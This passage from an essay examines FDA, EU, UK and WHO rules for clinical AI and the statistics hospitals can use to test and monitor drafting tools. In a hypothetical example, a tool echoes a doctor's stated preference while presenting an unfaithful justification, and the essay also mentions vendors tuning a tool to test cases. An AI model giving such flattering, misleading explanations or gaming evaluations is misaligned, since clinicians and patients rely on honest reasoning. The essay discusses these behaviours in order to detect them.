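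FDA is stricter about software for urgent decisions because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. For instance, software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is a device, while software that estimates a patient's future risk may be exempt. The agency hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out. An eleven-minute consultation at Penda Health also leaves little time to review the basis of advice, even though it isn't an emergency.

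To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that makers describe the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, how they developed and tested it, and the results of any clinical studies. A model card contains roughly the same information. With the source attributes gone, the guidance will be one of the main federal reasons for developers to publish it, though the guidance is non-binding and the exemption matters only to makers who want to avoid device regulation. Beyond what a model card covers, FDA recommends that the software point out relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing data. FDA also wants makers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading the user, which is sensible advice for any explanation.

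The second criterion may already be a problem for language models. FDA interprets the medical literature and similar sources as information that someone has independently verified and that omits nothing material. A tool that searches only current guidelines comes close to this standard, but a model that answers from its training on much of the web does not, and the guidance doesn't explain how FDA would treat such a model.

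### Whether a plausible explanation passes

The fourth criterion is ambiguous in a way that matters for language models. "The basis" of a recommendation can mean the facts and evidence that justify it, or whatever led the software to produce it. These can differ in a language model, whereas in CURB-65 the points both justify the score and produce it.

The tool from the first section recommends apixaban because the doctor mentioned her consultant's preference, but it gives kidney function and bleeding risk as its reasons. She can check both reasons against the record and a guideline, so if the basis means the justification, she can review it and the tool passes. The tool fails if the basis means the cause, because the explanation leaves out the remark that led to the recommendation.

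Parts of the guidance support the stricter reading. FDA wants users to understand "how the logic was applied for the patient" and makers to identify the inputs behind a recommendation. But a maker could meet the second request by stating that the model uses everything the doctor types, which would be true but unhelpful.

In practice, a plausible explanation that isn't faithful can probably meet this criterion, because FDA's recommendations on it don't include a check that the stated reasons affected the answer. The guidance mentions that some developers may need to run usability tests, but test users would understand the apixaban explanation and might like it.

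Being able to check the tool's reasons may be enough for a doctor making a single decision, and may be all the law was meant to secure. It is a poor basis for deciding whether to buy the tool, because it wouldn't show the hospital that the tool tends to repeat its users' opinions. A vendor could detect this with perturbation tests, running a few hundred cases with and without the user's opinion, and could publish how often the recommendation changed. FDA could ask for that figure without requiring anyone to explain the model's weights.

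Letting doctors review the basis for a tool's answer does not ensure that they review it well. Physicians in the CORA study could see the cited passages but still sometimes abandoned a correct answer for the tool's incorrect one.

### Europe, the UK and the WHO

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both the makers of high-risk AI systems and the organizations that use them. Article 13 requires makers to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias and overriding its output. Article 26 requires a hospital that uses the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

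These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since July 27 postponed them until December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as triage of emergency patients, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment, including many medical devices. A tool that only drafts letters may fall into neither group.

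The UK has no general AI law. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA, treats some medical AI as devices. A separate safety standard, DCB0160, requires NHS organizations in England that introduce health software to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards, so the hospital shares responsibility with the vendor. The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models (models that can take in images and other data as well as text) is advisory. It recommends independent audits of widely used models after release, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age or disability.

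### Why experience doesn't reveal a tool's errors

Much of this regulation relies on professionals to notice when a tool is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether professionals learn a tool's weaknesses through experience with it. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians, and the results are discouraging.

Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and didn't work at all in the second. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues define the correct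 rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | First experiment, "high" label | First experiment, "low" label | Second experiment, "high" label | Second experiment, "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of patients who got the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' average rating | 70 | 51 | 68 | 47 |
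| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians gave the drug to more of the patients with the "high" label, so more of those patients recovered, about 65% compared with 48% of the others (89% × 70% + 11% × 20%, and the same calculation for the other group). A physician who remembered only which patients got better would conclude that the AI was right, although the label had helped to cause the difference in recovery.

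That can't explain the second experiment, where 70% of each group recovered whatever the physicians did. The physicians still rated the drug 20 points higher for patients with the "high" label. Some may have misunderstood the scale, since ratings of 70 and 68 are close to the percentage of treated patients who recovered. But then they should have rated the drug at about 70 for the other group as well.

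Only the 105 physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability. They gave it an average of 3.65 out of 5, after 60 patients whose outcomes contradicted it. Physicians who rated it higher didn't follow the labels significantly more, which is another reason not to judge a tool by asking staff whether they trust it.

The physicians had some reason to follow the labels. They knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients, and may have assumed that somebody had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the labels could have been sensible. The study had no group that worked without labels, and its physicians came from an online survey platform that relies on people to report their own profession. An earlier study by the same team found a similar pattern in lay people who weren't told that the labels came from an AI, so the problem may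 have more to do with labels than with AI.

One doctor treats too few patients to be sure, even if she makes the right comparison. In the first experiment, she would have treated about 27 patients with the "high" label and 17 with the other. If 70% of each group recovered, the data would still fit a true difference of nearly 30 percentage points in either direction. In a real clinic, she often doesn't learn the outcome either. A department can pool the records of everyone who uses the tool and check cases that no individual would think to question.

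### Testing on past cases

Suppose a hospital writes 2,000 discharge summaries a month and is considering the drafting tool with the invented card. It can test the tool on last year's patients before any doctor depends on it:

1. **Define a serious error.** The department does this before it sees any drafts. It might choose any error that could harm the patient if nobody corrected it, such as a missing allergy or a wrong dose.
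2. **Choose the cases.** A random sample shows how often errors occur. A separate set of difficult cases, such as patients with 15 medicines or three changes of ward, shows what kinds of errors to expect. The department keeps the results apart, because the difficult cases would inflate the error rate.
3. **Remove the answers.** The record of an old case often contains the summary that a doctor wrote at the time. The tool must not see it.
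4. **Run the real product.** Staff use the version, settings and templates that the wards would have, on notes as messy as they normally are.
5. **Judge the drafts.** Two clinicians list what each summary has to contain before they read the draft. If they read the draft first, they are less likely to notice what it leaves out.

The reviewers should also score the summaries that doctors wrote for the same patients, without knowing which summaries came from the tool. If 4% of the tool's drafts contain a serious error, the tool may still compare well with the department's doctors if 6% of their summaries contain one. The tool and the doctors may also make different errors, in which case a doctor who edits the draft could do better than either alone.

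For a tool that answers clinical questions, the department needs to test its staff along with the tool. If staff record their own answers before seeing the tool's, the department can calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

The cases where the tool failed are also useful for training users. A doctor who has seen the tool omit an allergy from one of her own hospital's records will probably remember that longer than a percentage on a card. *Do as AI say* (2021), a study of how physicians respond to advice, suggests showing new users a library of test cases that demonstrate a system's strengths and weaknesses, though it describes the best way to do this as an open question.

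### How many outputs to review

If the reviewers find no serious error in 100 random drafts, the department may be tempted to conclude that serious errors almost never happen. But if the true rate were 3%, the chance of 100 drafts without a single one would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample of 100 is therefore still compatible with a rate of about 3%. The usual shortcut is to divide three by the number of outputs:

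**Highest rate still compatible with no errors** ≈ 3 ÷ number of outputs reviewed

| Outputs reviewed, no serious error found | Highest compatible rate | Serious errors a month in 2,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
| 100 | 3% | 60 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |

For 30 outputs, the shortcut gives 10%, slightly more than the exact figure. These are 95% confidence limits, so a tool with an error rate above the limit would still produce a sample with no errors up to one time in twenty.

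The calculation also assumes that reviewers find every error, but the physicians in Biro's study of drafted messages missed some. If the hospital's reviewers catch only half of the serious errors, a clean sample of 100 is compatible with a rate of 6%. The department can estimate what share they catch by planting errors in the drafts. If the reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors, they catch about three quarters, and the 3% becomes 4%.

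Subgroups need their own samples. Among 300 random drafts, perhaps 30 are for patients who needed an interpreter. If reviewers find no errors in those 30, the error rate for that group could still be almost 10%, even though the result for all 300 looks excellent. The department can address this by drawing extra drafts from that group. Detecting a difference between two groups takes far more work. If the tool makes serious errors in 8% of drafts for one group and 4% for another, the department would need to review about 550 drafts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few departments can do that, but several hospitals using the same tool could pool their results.

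A perturbation test takes less work for some questions. Staff can take 50 records, change only the patient's sex or first language, and compare the drafts for the two versions of each record. Differences are easier to spot because the rest of the record stays the same, but staff have to repeat each run because drafts can also differ by chance.

### After launch

Testing on past cases can't show what happens when tired people use the tool in a hurry, so the department has to keep sampling after launch. Reviewing 25 summaries a week would give it a sample of 300 in 12 weeks. It should choose them at random from everything the tool produced, including drafts that doctors signed without changes. If it relies on staff to report problems, it will count only the errors that somebody noticed.

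The reviewers should compare the draft with the signed version to see which of the tool's errors the doctor corrected. Any that remain are failures of the checking as well as the tool, and only these reach the patient's family doctor.

The department also needs a rule for when to pause the tool and investigate, set before launch so that managers don't have to argue about it when the tool fails. With 25 summaries a week, it might pause the tool if two or more contain a serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is 1%, that happens by chance in about 2.6% of weeks, or once every nine months. If the rate rises to 10%, the rule leads to a pause in 73% of weeks, but if it rises only to 5%, the figure is 36%.

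### After each update

A vendor can change the model, its built-in instructions or the documents it searches, and the screen may look the same afterwards. Results from the old version are only a rough guide to the new one, so a department should keep separate counts for each version. With four updates a year, a department that reviews 25 summaries a week reaches 300 summaries only about a week before the next version arrives, so it can't wait for the weekly sample to find out whether an update made things worse.

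A fixed set of past cases gives a faster answer. Suppose that, on 200 test cases, the new version corrects 14 of the old version's failures but fails on ten cases the old one handled well, all involving doses for patients with poor kidney function. The number handled well rises from 180 to 184, which the vendor could fairly call an improvement. The department will see the new failures only if it reads the cases whose results changed. It should keep the test cases from the vendor, which could otherwise adjust the tool to them, and replace some of the cases each year as treatments change.

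The hospital can do none of this unless it knows an update is coming. Before signing a contract, it can ask for advance notice, a visible version number, time to run its tests, and the right to stay on the old version or switch the tool off if the new version fails.

### Recording overrides and harm

Many systems can log how often staff reject a tool's advice, but this number is hard to interpret on its own. At Penda, where nearly all the advice was sound, a high override rate mostly meant that staff were rejecting good advice. Elsewhere, it could mean that the tool gives bad advice.

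A department can learn more by reviewing a sample of both accepted and rejected advice. In a hypothetical month, staff accept 300 of 400 alerts and override the other 100. Reviewers check 50 from each group and find that the tool was right in 30 of the overridden alerts and wrong in three of the accepted ones. At those rates, staff rejected about 60 pieces of good advice and accepted about 18 pieces of bad advice. The estimate of 18 is very rough because it comes from three cases, but the override log would have contained none of those errors.

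When a patient is harmed, investigators need to know what the tool produced at the time. Asking the same question later may give a different answer, and the vendor may have replaced the model. The record should therefore include the input, the output, the model version, what the clinician did with the output and what happened to the patient. It should also include near misses. If a pharmacist notices that a summary omits an allergy, the ward can check that week's other summaries for the same fault before a patient gets a drug they are allergic to.
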